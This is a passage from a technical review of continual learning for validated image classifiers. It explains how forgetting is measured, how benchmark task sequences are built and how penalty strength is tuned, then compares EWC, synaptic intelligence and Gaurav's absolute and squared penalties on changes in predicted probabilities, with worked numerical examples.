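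The ratio makes methods comparable, but averaging over steps hides short failures. If a model got everything wrong for 6 of 600 steps and matched joint training for the rest, its stability gap on this measure would be only 1%. Someone who relies on the model during those 6 steps needs to know how far accuracy drops and for how long. Zhankov reports both the fall in percentage points and the time the model takes to recover. In his experiment, returning from the lowest point to the earlier accuracy took about 16% of the 500 steps in a task, or roughly 80 steps, though this varied widely between runs. At one training step a minute, that recovery would take over an hour.

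The temporary dip in performance on old tasks matters most for a model that stays in service while it trains. If the developer instead trains a copy and keeps the old model in service until the copy has been tested, users never encounter the dip. But a developer with a limited computing budget may stop training before the copy has recovered, so the final test still has to include the old tasks. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* also warns that when a model learns in service, an attacker who controls the incoming data could trigger the dip by changing that data suddenly.

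### The usual test sequences

Researchers usually make a sequence of tasks by altering or dividing an existing dataset.

| Sequence | How the tasks differ |
|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Each task shuffles the pixels of all the digits in its own fixed way |
| Rotated MNIST | Each task turns the digits by a different angle |
| Split MNIST | Each of five tasks adds two digits |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Each task adds some of the 100 classes, often in 5, 10 or 20 tasks |
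| Split MiniImagenet | Each of 20 tasks adds five classes of photographs |
| Mini-DomainNet | The same 126 classes appear as clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches |

These sequences take little compute and let researchers compare new methods with old ones. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) still uses split CIFAR-100 for its main experiments and describes it as widely used. Recent tests are harder mainly because they use longer sequences and more classes. Vahedifar and Zhang, for example, go up to 50 tasks and include a 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Ghiani and colleagues instead order real software samples by the date they first appeared, so the changes between tasks reflect changes that happened in the real world.

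The older sequences are limited by their use of artificial changes. De Lange and colleagues cite Farquhar and Gal's criticism of the common practice of testing on one dataset with its pixels shuffled in different ways. A car's camera doesn't encounter such changes, and a stop sign of unfamiliar design still looks much like the familiar one. The shuffles also differ from one another by about the same amount, so they can't be used to measure how forgetting depends on the similarity of tasks. Results on small, tidy sequences may also not carry over to other data. In De Lange and colleagues' own comparison, all the representative methods worked well on a balanced set of small photographs, but not all did on a large, unbalanced collection or on a sequence of very different recognition tasks.

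Separate output layers, which only work with task labels, are another weakness. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that if a task had only one class, the task label alone would reveal the answer. In Bhat and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, supplying the task label at test time raised the score of plain replay with 200 stored examples from 21.4% to 61.4%, and that of joint training from 70.6% to 86.2%.

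### Choosing λ without seeing the answers

A penalty's results depend on its strength, λ. Researchers often run the whole task sequence with several values of λ and keep the one with the best accuracy across all tasks. *Three scenarios for continual learning* objects that this breaks the rule that a model may visit each task only once and in order. In practice, a developer has to choose λ for task 2 before task 3 exists. De Lange and colleagues warn that the results may be too optimistic to reproduce in real continual learning. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) adds that tuning this way overfits the evaluation, and proposes separate phases for tuning and evaluation. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes a similar scheme for data streams, which uses one part of the stream for tuning and the rest for final training and testing.

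De Lange and colleagues propose a procedure that uses only the new task's data. The developer first trains a copy of the model without any stability bias to find the best accuracy the new task allows. The developer then trains again from the old model, with λ at its highest value. If accuracy on the new task falls short of the best by more than a tolerated amount, the developer lowers λ and tries again. For example, if the unbiased copy reaches 90% and the developer tolerates a loss of five points, they might start at λ = 1,000 and halve it until the model reaches 85%.

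This is a realistic way to choose λ, but it sets a minimum for new learning and no limit on forgetting. A safety case needs a limit on negative flips, and then the best accuracy on the new task within that limit. Checking the limit requires old images. The developer of a validated classifier may well have some, because the decisions that reviewers accepted can stay on file even when the training data is gone. If the developer uses these images to choose λ, the final test needs a different reviewed set, because the chosen model will look better on the images used to select it.

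### What a test designed for safety would report

Such a test would compare the updated model with the version that reviewers accepted, however many updates lie in between. It would list the negative and positive flips for each class, not only their difference, and show how confident the new model was in each new error. It would also report accuracy on the new task, because otherwise a copy of the old model would pass with no negative flips. That accuracy would be compared with the accuracy from joint training, or from plain training on the new data if joint training is impossible.

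The test sequence should resemble the changes the product will encounter, and the model should receive a task label only if one is available in the product. The developer would have to state how they chose λ and which images they used. Published scores are often averages over three to fifteen training runs, but a developer releases only one model. The developer therefore has to count flips on that model, and can use the spread between runs to judge how reliably the method would work next time.

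If the classifier learns while in service, the report should also give the lowest accuracy on each important class and how long the drop lasted. Testing after every step takes a lot of computation, so *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* used only 1,000 test images per task. If stop signs make up 0.5% of the images, a subset of that size could contain just five, so rare classes that are dangerous to misclassify need their own test images.

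An update can also leave an answer correct but make it easier to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term "robustness negative flip" for cases where an update makes the model vulnerable to small adversarial changes in an input that the old model could withstand. Finding these flips requires attacking both versions on the same images. The accuracy matrix has no column for inputs that belong to none of the tasks, so the developer has to test separately whether the updated model still recognises them as unfamiliar and whether its predicted probabilities are still reliable.

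## Penalties on moving important weights

The simplest stability penalty pulls every weight equally hard towards its old value. This restricts learning more than necessary, because some weights hardly affect the old task and could move freely to fit the new one. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to a weight more heavily the more it matters to the old task. They compare the penalty to springs of different stiffness. Many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so they expect one that suits the new task to lie close to the old solution.

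The first test of EWC used permuted MNIST, in which the pixels of handwritten digits are shuffled. Plain training on the second task ruined accuracy on the first. A penalty that held all weights equally preserved that accuracy much better, but the network could no longer learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and stayed accurate on the first. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) used shuffled and rotated digits and also found much less forgetting with EWC than with plain training, though new learning was slightly worse.

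### The old solution as a prior

EWC has a Bayesian justification. A prior is a distribution over possible weights before some data arrive, and a posterior is the distribution after taking the data into account. If A is the old data and B the new, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the new task's cross-entropy loss, summed over examples, with the sign reversed. The second is the posterior from the old task, which serves as the prior for the new one. It contains everything the old data imply about the weights, so a developer who could store it exactly would no longer need the old data. Nobody can compute it for a large network, so EWC uses an approximation.

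Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps. Let θ* be the weights at the end of the old task, where the old posterior peaks. The slope there is zero, so the first term that matters nearby is quadratic:

−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) + constant.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the function curves in each direction. It has an entry for every pair of weights, or 100 trillion entries for a network with 10 million weights. If the network's predictions on the old task are nearly perfect, H is approximately N times the Fisher information matrix F, where N is the number of old examples. EWC then keeps only the diagonal of F, which has one entry F_j for each weight, and replaces N with an adjustable strength λ. The objective becomes

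L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_j F_j (θ_j − θ*_j)².

The derivation also suggests a neutral value for λ, which counts every old and new example equally. If L_B is an average over the new examples, as it usually is in practice, this value is the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones. With 50,000 old images and 1,000 new ones, λ would be 50. A developer who follows Gaurav and puts checked decisions first would choose a higher value.

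### What the Fisher information measures

For a single weight, the Fisher information is

F_j = average over old inputs x of Σ_y p(y | x) (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_j)²,

where the sum runs over all classes y and p(y | x) is the old network's predicted probability. It is large if a small change in the weight would change the predictions a lot. More precisely, changing one weight by a small amount δ shifts the predicted distribution by about ½ F_j δ², as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) builds on this property. The EWC penalty is therefore an estimate of how much the old predictions have changed, based only on the weights. The developer needs the old inputs once, to compute F, and can then delete them.

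In a two-class classifier with one weight and an input of 1, F equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier gives to one class. F is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. In real networks, F varies greatly between weights. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) plotted the values for an image classifier trained with EWC and found that only a few weights had high ones, which leaves most of the network fairly free to change.

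Researchers compute F in several ways and often don't report which one they used. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five. The exact method needs a separate gradient for every class on every image. The empirical Fisher takes less computation because it uses only the correct class. Popular software libraries reduce computation further by squaring the summed gradient of a whole batch. If two images have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight, their squares add up to 2, but the square of their sum is zero, so the weight looks unimportant.

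Van de Ven tested these methods on CIFAR-10, in five tasks of two classes with a separate output layer for each, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Final accuracy was 69.5% without a penalty, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, 83.4% with the batch shortcut and 84.9% with the exact method. Using the exact method on just 500 old images gave 84.6%, and training took about as long as with the batch shortcut. On an easier sequence of digits, all five methods did equally well at their best λ, but the best λ differed by orders of magnitude between methods, so a developer can't simply copy λ from a published paper.

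### One weight between two tasks

In the earlier one-weight model, the old value was 0, the new task had the loss ½(θ − 1)² and the weight settled at 1/(1 + λ). EWC multiplies the penalty by the weight's importance F, so the weight now settles at

θ = 1/(1 + λF).

| λF | Where the weight settles |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

The pull towards the old value is λFθ, so it grows as the weight moves away from that value. At λF = 0.6, the pull is only 0.06 when the weight reaches 0.1, while the new task pulls with a force of 0.9. The weight stops at 0.625, where both forces are 0.375.

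The weight always moves a little, however large λF is, because the pull of a squared penalty shrinks to zero as the movement does. A penalty on the absolute size of the movement could keep the movement at exactly 0. One small movement is harmless, but the small movements of millions of weights can combine to change a network's decision. EWC makes such changes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

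### Importance recorded during training

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, use the same kind of spring but measure importance differently. Their method, synaptic intelligence (SI), records how much each weight contributes to the fall in the loss while the network is learning the task. When a training step changes weight j by Δθ_j, the loss changes by about g_j Δθ_j on that weight's account, where g_j is its gradient. The running total over all steps, with the sign reversed so that a fall in loss counts as positive, is

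ω_j = −Σ g_j Δθ_j.

At the end of the task, SI divides this total by the square of the weight's overall movement D_j and adds the result to the importance from earlier tasks:

Ω_j = Σ over past tasks of ω_j / (D_j² + ξ).

The small constant ξ prevents division by a number close to zero. The penalty on the next task is c Σ_j Ω_j (θ_j − θ*_j)², with c in the role of λ.

Suppose one weight lowered the loss by 0.8 while moving a distance of 2, and another lowered it by 0.2 while moving 0.5. Ignoring ξ, dividing each reduction by the squared distance gives importances of 0.2 and 0.8. The second weight contributed less in total but gets a penalty four times as strong, because it moved only a quarter as far and the distance is squared. For a simple quadratic loss, this division gives the correct penalty. If the old loss is ½h(θ − θ*)² and training moves the weight to θ* from a distance d away, the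 loss falls by ½hd². Dividing by d² leaves ½h, so with c = 1 the penalty equals the old loss.

A weight's total can also be negative if its movements raised the loss overall. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) sets negative totals to zero so that a new task can't reduce the protection carried over from earlier ones.

EWC measures importance at the finished old solution, in a separate computation after training, while SI measures it along the whole training path with almost no extra computation. A formula in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) implies that, under plain gradient descent, ω_j is the sum of the weight's squared updates divided by the learning rate. But training on small batches makes the gradients noisy, and Zenke and colleagues warn that this usually inflates the estimates,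 so c typically has to be below 1. SI also requires the developer to record these totals from the start of training. If a classifier has already passed its safety check without such a record, the developer can't reconstruct the totals without repeating the training, but can still compute the Fisher information for EWC if the old inputs are available.

### Weights that act together

Both methods give each weight its own quadratic penalty and ignore interactions between weights. Suppose the old predictions depend only on the sum of two weights, with an old loss of ½(θ₁ + θ₂)² and both weights at 0. Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 1, so the penalty at λ = 1 is ½θ₁² + ½θ₂².

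| Movement of the two weights | True rise in old loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 and +1 | 2 | 1 |

The penalty discourages a harmless change, and for a harmful one it is only half the resulting rise in the old loss. This error grows with the number of weights involved. If the old predictions depended on the sum of 100 weights and each moved by 0.1 in the same direction, the old loss would rise by 50, but the penalty would be 0.5. Van de Ven points to an extension of EWC by Ritter, Botev and Barber that relaxes the diagonal simplification.

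### An estimate that holds only near the old solution

EWC computes F once, at θ*, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the weights move away. For example, if a unit is off for every old image, its incoming weights have zero gradient, so they get zero importance and can move without penalty. If they move far enough, the unit may turn on for old images and change the network's predictions for them.

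Kirkpatrick and colleagues found evidence of this problem in networks that had learned to play Atari video games. They added random noise to a network's weights and measured how far its score in one game fell. Noise scaled to be smaller for weights with high Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher values do carry information about importance. They then added noise only to weights that, according to the Fisher information, should have had no effect on the score, but it fell as much as it had with the scaled noise. They concluded that EWC overestimates the certainty that some weights are unimportant, and that this is probably its main limitation.

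### Little protection for confident decisions

Another weakness is that EWC gives little importance to the confident correct decisions that a safety check is likely to approve. Gradients of the cross-entropy loss shrink as a correct prediction becomes more confident. With the empirical Fisher, an image's contribution to the importance of the output weights for its correct class is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of that class. This factor is 0.0001 at p = 0.99 and 8,100 times as large, 0.81, for an image that the network gets badly wrong, with p = 0.1. The classifier's old errors therefore have far more influence on which weights EWC protects than its confident correct answers do, which is the reverse of what Gaurav's argument requires.

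Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace EWC's poor results to this effect. They reverse the sign of all the network's output scores, but only while computing importance, so that a confident correct prediction looks like a confident mistake and yields a large gradient. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, instead divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the output plus a small constant. Confident and uncertain examples then count about equally, except those whose gradient is almost zero.

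Wiest compared the methods on a vision transformer, a current type of image network, using ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. At each method's best settings, final accuracy was 29.0% with plain training, 59.8% with EWC, 56.9% with Liu and Chang's correction and 63.3% with Wiest's. In a stricter test, Wiest chose λ on separate validation data and repeated the comparison over ten class orders. The advantage of Wiest's correction over EWC fell from 3.5 points to 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1. EWC thus still prevents much of the forgetting in a modern network, and correcting its importance estimates improves accuracy modestly.

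### Penalties that pile up

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for each completed task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. In a criticism published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018, Huszár showed that this method counts the early tasks more than once from the third task on.

In the one-weight example with λF = 1, the best value is 0 for task A and 1 for task B, and the weight settles at 0.5 as a compromise. Before task C, EWC adds a penalty centred on 0.5 and keeps the one centred on 0. If both have a strength of 1, their sum is lowest at 0.25. Training on task C would then move the weight from 0.5 to 0.25, closer to the best value for task A, even if task C didn't depend on this weight. The consistent Bayesian solution is a single penalty of strength 2 centred on 0.5, which would leave the weight where it is.

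Huszár adds that a developer can offset the bias by giving later tasks a higher λ, so the bias may never appear in experiments that tune λ automatically. The EWC team replied that the penalty was empirically robust. Both can be right, because a penalty can be wrongly derived and still work well after tuning.

Online EWC, which Schwarz and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps one running importance for each weight, as Liu and Chang describe:

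new importance = γ × old importance + F on the latest task.

The penalty is centred on the latest weights, and the decay factor γ sets how quickly old tasks lose influence. With γ = 1 and the same λ for every task, the penalty is the same as Huszár's single penalty. With γ = 0.9, the first task's importance falls to 35% of its original value after ten further tasks.

Both the decay and the moving centre are a concern for a validated classifier. The approved version is usually the first one, and each update would weaken its protection and move the penalty's centre to newer weights. Setting γ = 1 removes the decay. Double counting favours the first task, but by an amount that nobody chose, so a developer who wants to favour that task should instead give it a higher λ in the single penalty.

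### When new classes join old ones

Weight penalties work worst in class-incremental learning. If the developer has stored no old examples, every image in the new training data belongs to a new class, so training can reduce the loss by lowering the scores of all the old classes on every image. The penalty limits this only to the extent that the old classes' output weights have high importance, and EWC underestimates their importance when the old predictions were confident. The Fisher information also comes only from old images, so it contains nothing about how to tell an old class from a new one.

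EWC barely helped in one of Wiest's experiments, in which a network learned to label the pixels of photographs with 15 kinds of object and then with five more. The score, which measures the overlap between the labelled and true areas, was 0.092 after plain training and 0.095 with EWC. Liu and Chang's correction raised it to 0.308, and Wiest's raised it to 0.468. Much of EWC's failure here therefore seems to have come from its importance estimates rather than from penalising weight changes. However, Wiest's stricter test did not cover this task.

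### Which layers may change

A developer can also freeze some layers and apply the penalty only to the rest. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, tested whether this choice changes which method comes out best. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network built from eight blocks of layers, and allowed only the last one, two, three or six blocks to change, or all eight. They compared online EWC, SI and three methods of other kinds on five datasets, with 11 task orders for each. The network knew which task each test image came from. These are their averages for CIFAR-100, in ten tasks of ten classes:

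| Trainable blocks | Online EWC, accuracy | Online EWC, forgetting | SI, accuracy | SI, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 52% | 2 points | 57% | 4 points |
| Last 2 | 59% | 2 points | 61% | 9 points |
| Last 3 | 62% | 2 points | 62% | 14 points |
| Last 6 | 64% | 3 points | 62% | 18 points |
| All 8 | 65% | 3 points | 63% | 18 points |

SI was five points better with one trainable block and two points worse with all eight. The five-point difference is much larger than the variation between task orders, but the two-point difference is about as large as that variation. Iordache and colleagues compared full rankings of the five methods using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Averaged over pairs of depths, τ ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 across datasets, so changing the depth reversed the order of between about a tenth and a quarter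 of the pairs of methods on average.

For a validated classifier, the forgetting columns matter more than the ranking. With all blocks trainable, SI and online EWC end at nearly the same average accuracy. Adding the forgetting back to those figures shows that SI's accuracy on a typical task peaked at about 79% before later tasks reduced it, while online EWC's peaked at only about 68% but then barely fell. A developer who most wants to preserve checked decisions would therefore prefer online EWC here, though it learns new tasks much less well. Learning without forgetting, which preserves the old network's outputs instead of its weights, reached 80% with seven points of forgetting.

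Freezing more layers didn't always lower accuracy. On ordinary MNIST digits, online EWC reached 98% with only the last block trainable and 89% with all eight blocks trainable, and SI reached 96% and 80%.

Iordache and colleagues used the same settings for each method at every depth, with λ = 5,000 for online EWC and c = 100 for SI, and they acknowledge that this may explain some of the changes in ranking. Their networks also started from random weights, so the frozen blocks were untrained. In a validated classifier the frozen layers would already be useful, and training only the last block might reduce accuracy much less than it did on CIFAR-100.

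## Penalties on changes in the predicted probabilities

Reviewers who approve a classifier look at its outputs rather than its weights. EWC penalises changes in the weights and relies on the Fisher information to link those changes to the outputs. Gaurav instead penalises an estimate of how much the predicted probabilities on old data have changed since the end of the old task. He calls this the "absolute amount of forgetting". It differs from forgetting in the usual sense because probabilities can change a good deal before accuracy falls.

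### From moving weights to changing probabilities

Let P_m(x) be the probability that the network gives to class m on input x. Let θ* be the weights at the end of the old task, and Δ_j = θ_j − θ*_j the distance that weight j has moved since. If the movements are small, a first-order expansion gives

change in P_m(x) ≈ Σ_j Δ_j ∂P_m(x)/∂θ_j,

where the derivatives are those at θ*. Some terms in this sum are positive and others negative, so they can partly cancel. By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is never larger than the sum of the sizes:

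|Σ_j Δ_j ∂P_m(x)/∂θ_j| ≤ Σ_j |Δ_j| |∂P_m(x)/∂θ_j|.

Averaging both sides over the N old inputs gives Gaurav's bound,

average change in P_m ≲ Σ_j C_j |θ_j − θ*_j|,

C_j = (1/N) Σ_x |∂P_m(x)/∂θ_j|.

C_j, the mean absolute gradient, serves as the importance of weight j. The inequality makes the method practical because it separates the data from the movement of the weights, so the developer can compute C_j once, at the end of the old task, and doesn't need the old images again.

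In an example with two weights and two old images, the gradients of the probability are 0.2 and −0.3 on the first image and 0.4 and 0.1 on the second. If both weights increase by 0.1, the probability falls by 0.01 on the first image and rises by 0.05 on the second, so the average size of the change is 0.03. The importances are 0.3 and 0.2, which gives a bound of 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. The bound is too high because it does not account for the two weights' effects partly cancelling on the first image.

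*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) had already used the same first-order expansion and taken the average size of the output's gradient as a weight's importance, which it then put into a squared penalty like EWC's. The method needs no labels because the importance depends only on how sensitive the output is to the weight, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled images from the place where the system operates. To save computation, the method uses the gradient of the squared length of the output vector instead of a separate gradient for each output. Gaurav's contribution was to keep the absolute value in the penalty, to work with probabilities, and to offer a choice of which probabilities count.

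### Absolute, squared and mixed penalties

Gaurav calls his family of methods direct minimisation, or DM. The absolute-value version, DM-L1, uses the bound as it stands:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σ_j C_j |θ_j − θ*_j|.

DM-L2 starts from the squared change in the probability and replaces C_j with the mean squared gradient, S_j:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σ_j S_j (θ_j − θ*_j)².

DM-E0.5 weights the two penalties equally. Statisticians call such a mixture an elastic net.

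When there are several earlier tasks, the developer adds one penalty per task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. The developer can merge squared penalties into one, but not absolute penalties with different centres, so using absolute penalties means storing the importances and old weights for every task.

Absolute penalties also combine differently from squared ones. In the earlier example of a weight that was 0 after task A and 0.5 after task B, two equal squared penalties pulled it to 0.25. Two equal absolute penalties cancel everywhere between 0 and 0.5, so the weight can move freely in that range. If task A's importance is higher, the combined penalties pull the weight back to 0. This could suit a classifier whose first version is the validated one, because the penalty for that version stays centred on its weights and the developer can make it the strongest.

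### How a "weaker" bias can retain more

Gaurav describes the absolute penalty as a weaker stability bias than EWC's, but recommends it for keeping more of the old behaviour. He concludes that "weakening the stability bias can lead to better preservation of past knowledge". The one-weight example shows how a penalty can be a weaker stability bias and still keep more of the old behaviour.

The weight θ has an old value of 0, and the new task's loss, ½(θ − 1)², is lowest at θ = 1. Between 0 and 1, the new task pulls the weight forward with a force of 1 − θ, while the penalty λC|θ| pulls it back with a constant force of λC. At λC = 0.6, the two forces are equal at θ = 0.4, so the weight settles there. At λC = 1, the penalty's force equals the new task's pull at θ = 0, where that pull is strongest, so the weight stays at exactly 0. Under EWC at the same strength, the weight would move to 0.5,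 because EWC's penalty acts like a spring and has no pull until the weight has moved.

The comparison reverses when the new task wants to move the weight far. The table shows where the weight settles if λC, or λF for EWC, is 1:

| Value that the new task prefers | Absolute penalty | EWC's squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 |

When the new task's preferred value is 10, the absolute penalty is the weaker of the two. Its pull is still 1 when the weight reaches 9, whereas the spring's pull is already 5 when the weight reaches 5. But the absolute penalty blocks small changes entirely, because a weight stays at its old value if the slope of the new loss there is no steeper than λC. If a new task favours small shifts in most weights and large shifts in a few, the spring lets all of them move and the absolute penalty only those few.

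Gaurav compares this with ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients and shrinks them all, and LASSO, which penalises their absolute values and sets many to exactly zero. Here the penalty applies to changes in the weights, so many of the changes become zero. In Bayesian terms, a squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the old weights, and an absolute penalty to a Laplace prior. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak at the old value and thicker tails, so it favours solutions in which most weights stay the same and a few change a lot.

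The mathematics doesn't show whether this retains more overall, which depends on how much the old decisions rely on the few weights that do move. If they rely on those weights heavily, moving them to 9 could do more damage than moving every weight a little.

The same λ also has different effects in the two DM penalties, which explains part of the puzzle. For one weight and one old image, the estimated change in the probability, d, is the size of the gradient times the size of the weight's movement. The DM-L1 penalty is λd and the DM-L2 penalty is λd². A probability can't change by more than 1, so d² is normally smaller than d. DM-L2 pulls the weight back 2d times as hard as DM-L1, so it pulls harder only if d is above 0.5. At d = 0.01, DM-L1, supposedly the weaker penalty, pulls 50 times as hard as DM-L2. Comparing the two at the same λ therefore favours DM-L1 on retention for a reason that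 has little to do with its shape. A fair comparison would match them on new learning and then measure how much each retains.

Gaurav also uses "weaker" in a second sense, for DM-L2. When the penalty protects the true label's probability, its importances S_j are never larger than the corresponding empirical Fisher values, so its pull is weaker than EWC's at the same λ. A larger λ offsets this to the extent that the difference is only one of scale.

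"Exactly 0" describes the minimum of the objective, which ordinary training doesn't quite reach. In Gaurav's formula, the stability update is −λC_j times the sign of the movement, and the sign of zero is zero. At λC = 1.2, the first gradient step therefore still moves the weight away from its old value, because the stability update is zero at that point. From the second step on, the full penalty gradient of 1.2 moves the weight back, and it then jitters within about two step lengths of the old value. Gaurav trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps, at a learning rate of 0.0001, so the jitter of any one weight would be tiny. LASSO software typically holds a weight exactly still by using a different update, which takes a step on the new loss alone, then shifts the weight back by the learning rate times λC, stopping at the old value if the shift would carry the weight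 past it.

Another advantage of the constant force is that it acts at full strength as soon as a weight leaves its old value. EWC's force grows with the weight's distance from that value, so it is weak during the first steps on a new task.

### Four choices of what to preserve

The bound applies to one class at a time, so the developer can choose which probabilities it covers. Gaurav works out four cases. Writing y for the true label, the importance of weight j is the average over old images of

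- Case I: Σ_m |∂P_m/∂θ_j|
- Case II: Σ_m P_m |∂P_m/∂θ_j|
- Case III: |∂P_y/∂θ_j|
- Case IV: P_y |∂P_y/∂θ_j|

The multipliers in cases II and IV are the old model's probabilities. The formulas implement the four kinds of protection introduced earlier. Case I preserves every output, and case II does so in proportion to the old model's confidence, for safety-calibrated systems. Case III preserves the true label's probability, which serves the usual aim of keeping average accuracy stable, and case IV does the same but weights the penalty by the old value of that probability.

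Suppose the old model looks at a road sign and predicts "stop" with probability 0.7, "give way" with 0.2 and "no entry" with 0.1. Increasing a certain weight lowers the first probability at a rate of 0.3 and raises the other two at rates of 0.2 and 0.1. The image then adds the following amounts to that weight's importance, before averaging:

| | If the sign is a stop sign | If it is a give-way sign |
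|---|---|---|
| Case I | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Case II | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Case III | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Case IV | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Cases I and II give the same result whether the old model was right or wrong, so they preserve errors along with correct decisions. They also need no labels, so a developer could compute them on unlabelled images from service, as Aljundi and colleagues did with their importances. In this example, an old error gets two thirds of the protection that a correct decision gets in case III, and less than a fifth in case IV.

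With only two classes, most of these differences disappear. The two probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are equal in size and opposite in sign. Cases II and III are then identical, and case I is exactly twice as large, which halving λ would offset. Only case IV remains a separate method. The choice between the first three therefore matters more for classifying 43 kinds of road sign than for distinguishing the digits 0 and 1.

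Developers can go beyond the four cases. Gaurav gives the example of a system for detecting outliers, where preserving the "reject" class may be most important. A developer could compute a separate bound for each class and multiply the bound for "stop" by ten.

### Case IV also penalises improvement

Gaurav wants case IV to apply a penalty only when a correctly classified input becomes a misclassified one. It should therefore penalise a fall in the true label's probability from 1 to 0 but not a rise from 0 to 1. The formula approximately avoids penalising rises. If the true label had a probability of 0.05, the multiplier is 0.05, so raising the probability to 0.95 gives an estimated penalty of 0.045, compared with 0.9 in case III.

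But the formula uses the absolute value of the change, so a rise and an equal fall receive the same penalty. If the old model gave the correct class a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 whether the new model raises that to 0.9 or lowers it to 0.3. The rise makes a correct decision more secure, while the fall may well reverse it. Case IV therefore penalises changes to old errors only lightly, as Gaurav intended, but it discourages changes in either direction to decisions that were already fairly confident.

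A one-sided penalty would need two importances for each weight. One would be the average fall in the true label's probability when the weight increases, counting rises as zero, and the other would be the same average when the weight decreases. The triangle inequality also holds when only falls are counted, so the penalty would still bound the first-order loss of probability. It would double the storage but let training strengthen correct decisions without penalty.

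### How much confident decisions count

The previous section showed that the old model's errors influence EWC's importances far more than its confident correct decisions do. Penalties on probabilities reduce this imbalance. The Fisher information uses the gradient of log P, where P is the probability of the true label, and this equals the gradient of P divided by P. Using the gradient of P instead therefore multiplies each image's gradient by P, which shrinks the influence of images that the old model got badly wrong. DM-L2 in case III is in effect EWC with each old image's contribution multiplied by P².

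The table shows how much an image contributes to the importance of the output weights for its true class, leaving out a factor that depends on the network's internal signals. Only the proportions within a row matter, because λ sets the overall scale.

| Old probability of the true label | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, empirical Fisher | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| DM-L2, case III | 0.0081 | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
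| DM-L1, case III | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| DM-L1, case IV | 0.009 | 0.125 | 0.0098 |

In case III, the bad error counts about 83 times as much as the confident correct decision with DM-L2 and 9 times as much with DM-L1, far less than with EWC. In case IV, these two decisions count about equally. The decision at 0.5 counts most in all three DM rows. This is defensible because borderline decisions are the ones a small change would reverse, but it suits case II's purpose less well. In a two-class system whose engineers set a braking threshold at 0.95, an image at 0.5 has over eight times the influence of one at 0.97, although the image at 0.97 is much closer to the threshold.

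This happens because softmax is nearly flat around 0.99, so a small change in the class scores barely changes the probability and the gradient is close to zero. Aljundi and colleagues avoided vanishing gradients by measuring the sensitivity of the network's output function instead of its loss. But according to Liu and Chang, who analysed this measure on the raw class scores, before softmax, it gives high importance to the weights behind a class with a strongly negative score, even though that class has almost no probability. Protecting those weights needlessly restricts new learning. Gaurav's penalties include softmax, so they avoid this problem but undervalue confident decisions.

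### A threshold on the estimated forgetting

As the one-weight model showed, a given λ doesn't fix how much old behaviour the model may lose. Gaurav's answer is to set the limit directly. With G for the penalty and c for the most forgetting that the developer will accept, the objective becomes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) · I(G(θ) ≤ c) + λ G(θ),

where I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. While the estimate is within the limit, training proceeds as before. When the estimate exceeds c, the new task's loss drops out, and training does nothing but reduce G until it is back within the limit.

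In the one-weight example, let C be 0.2 and λ be 0.5. The pull λC is only 0.1, so without a threshold the weight would settle at 0.9, with an estimated change in probability of 0.18. If the threshold c is 0.05, the new loss switches off as soon as the weight passes 0.25, and the weight then hovers around that value. The threshold now determines where the weight ends up, and λ mainly affects how fast it comes back after passing 0.25.

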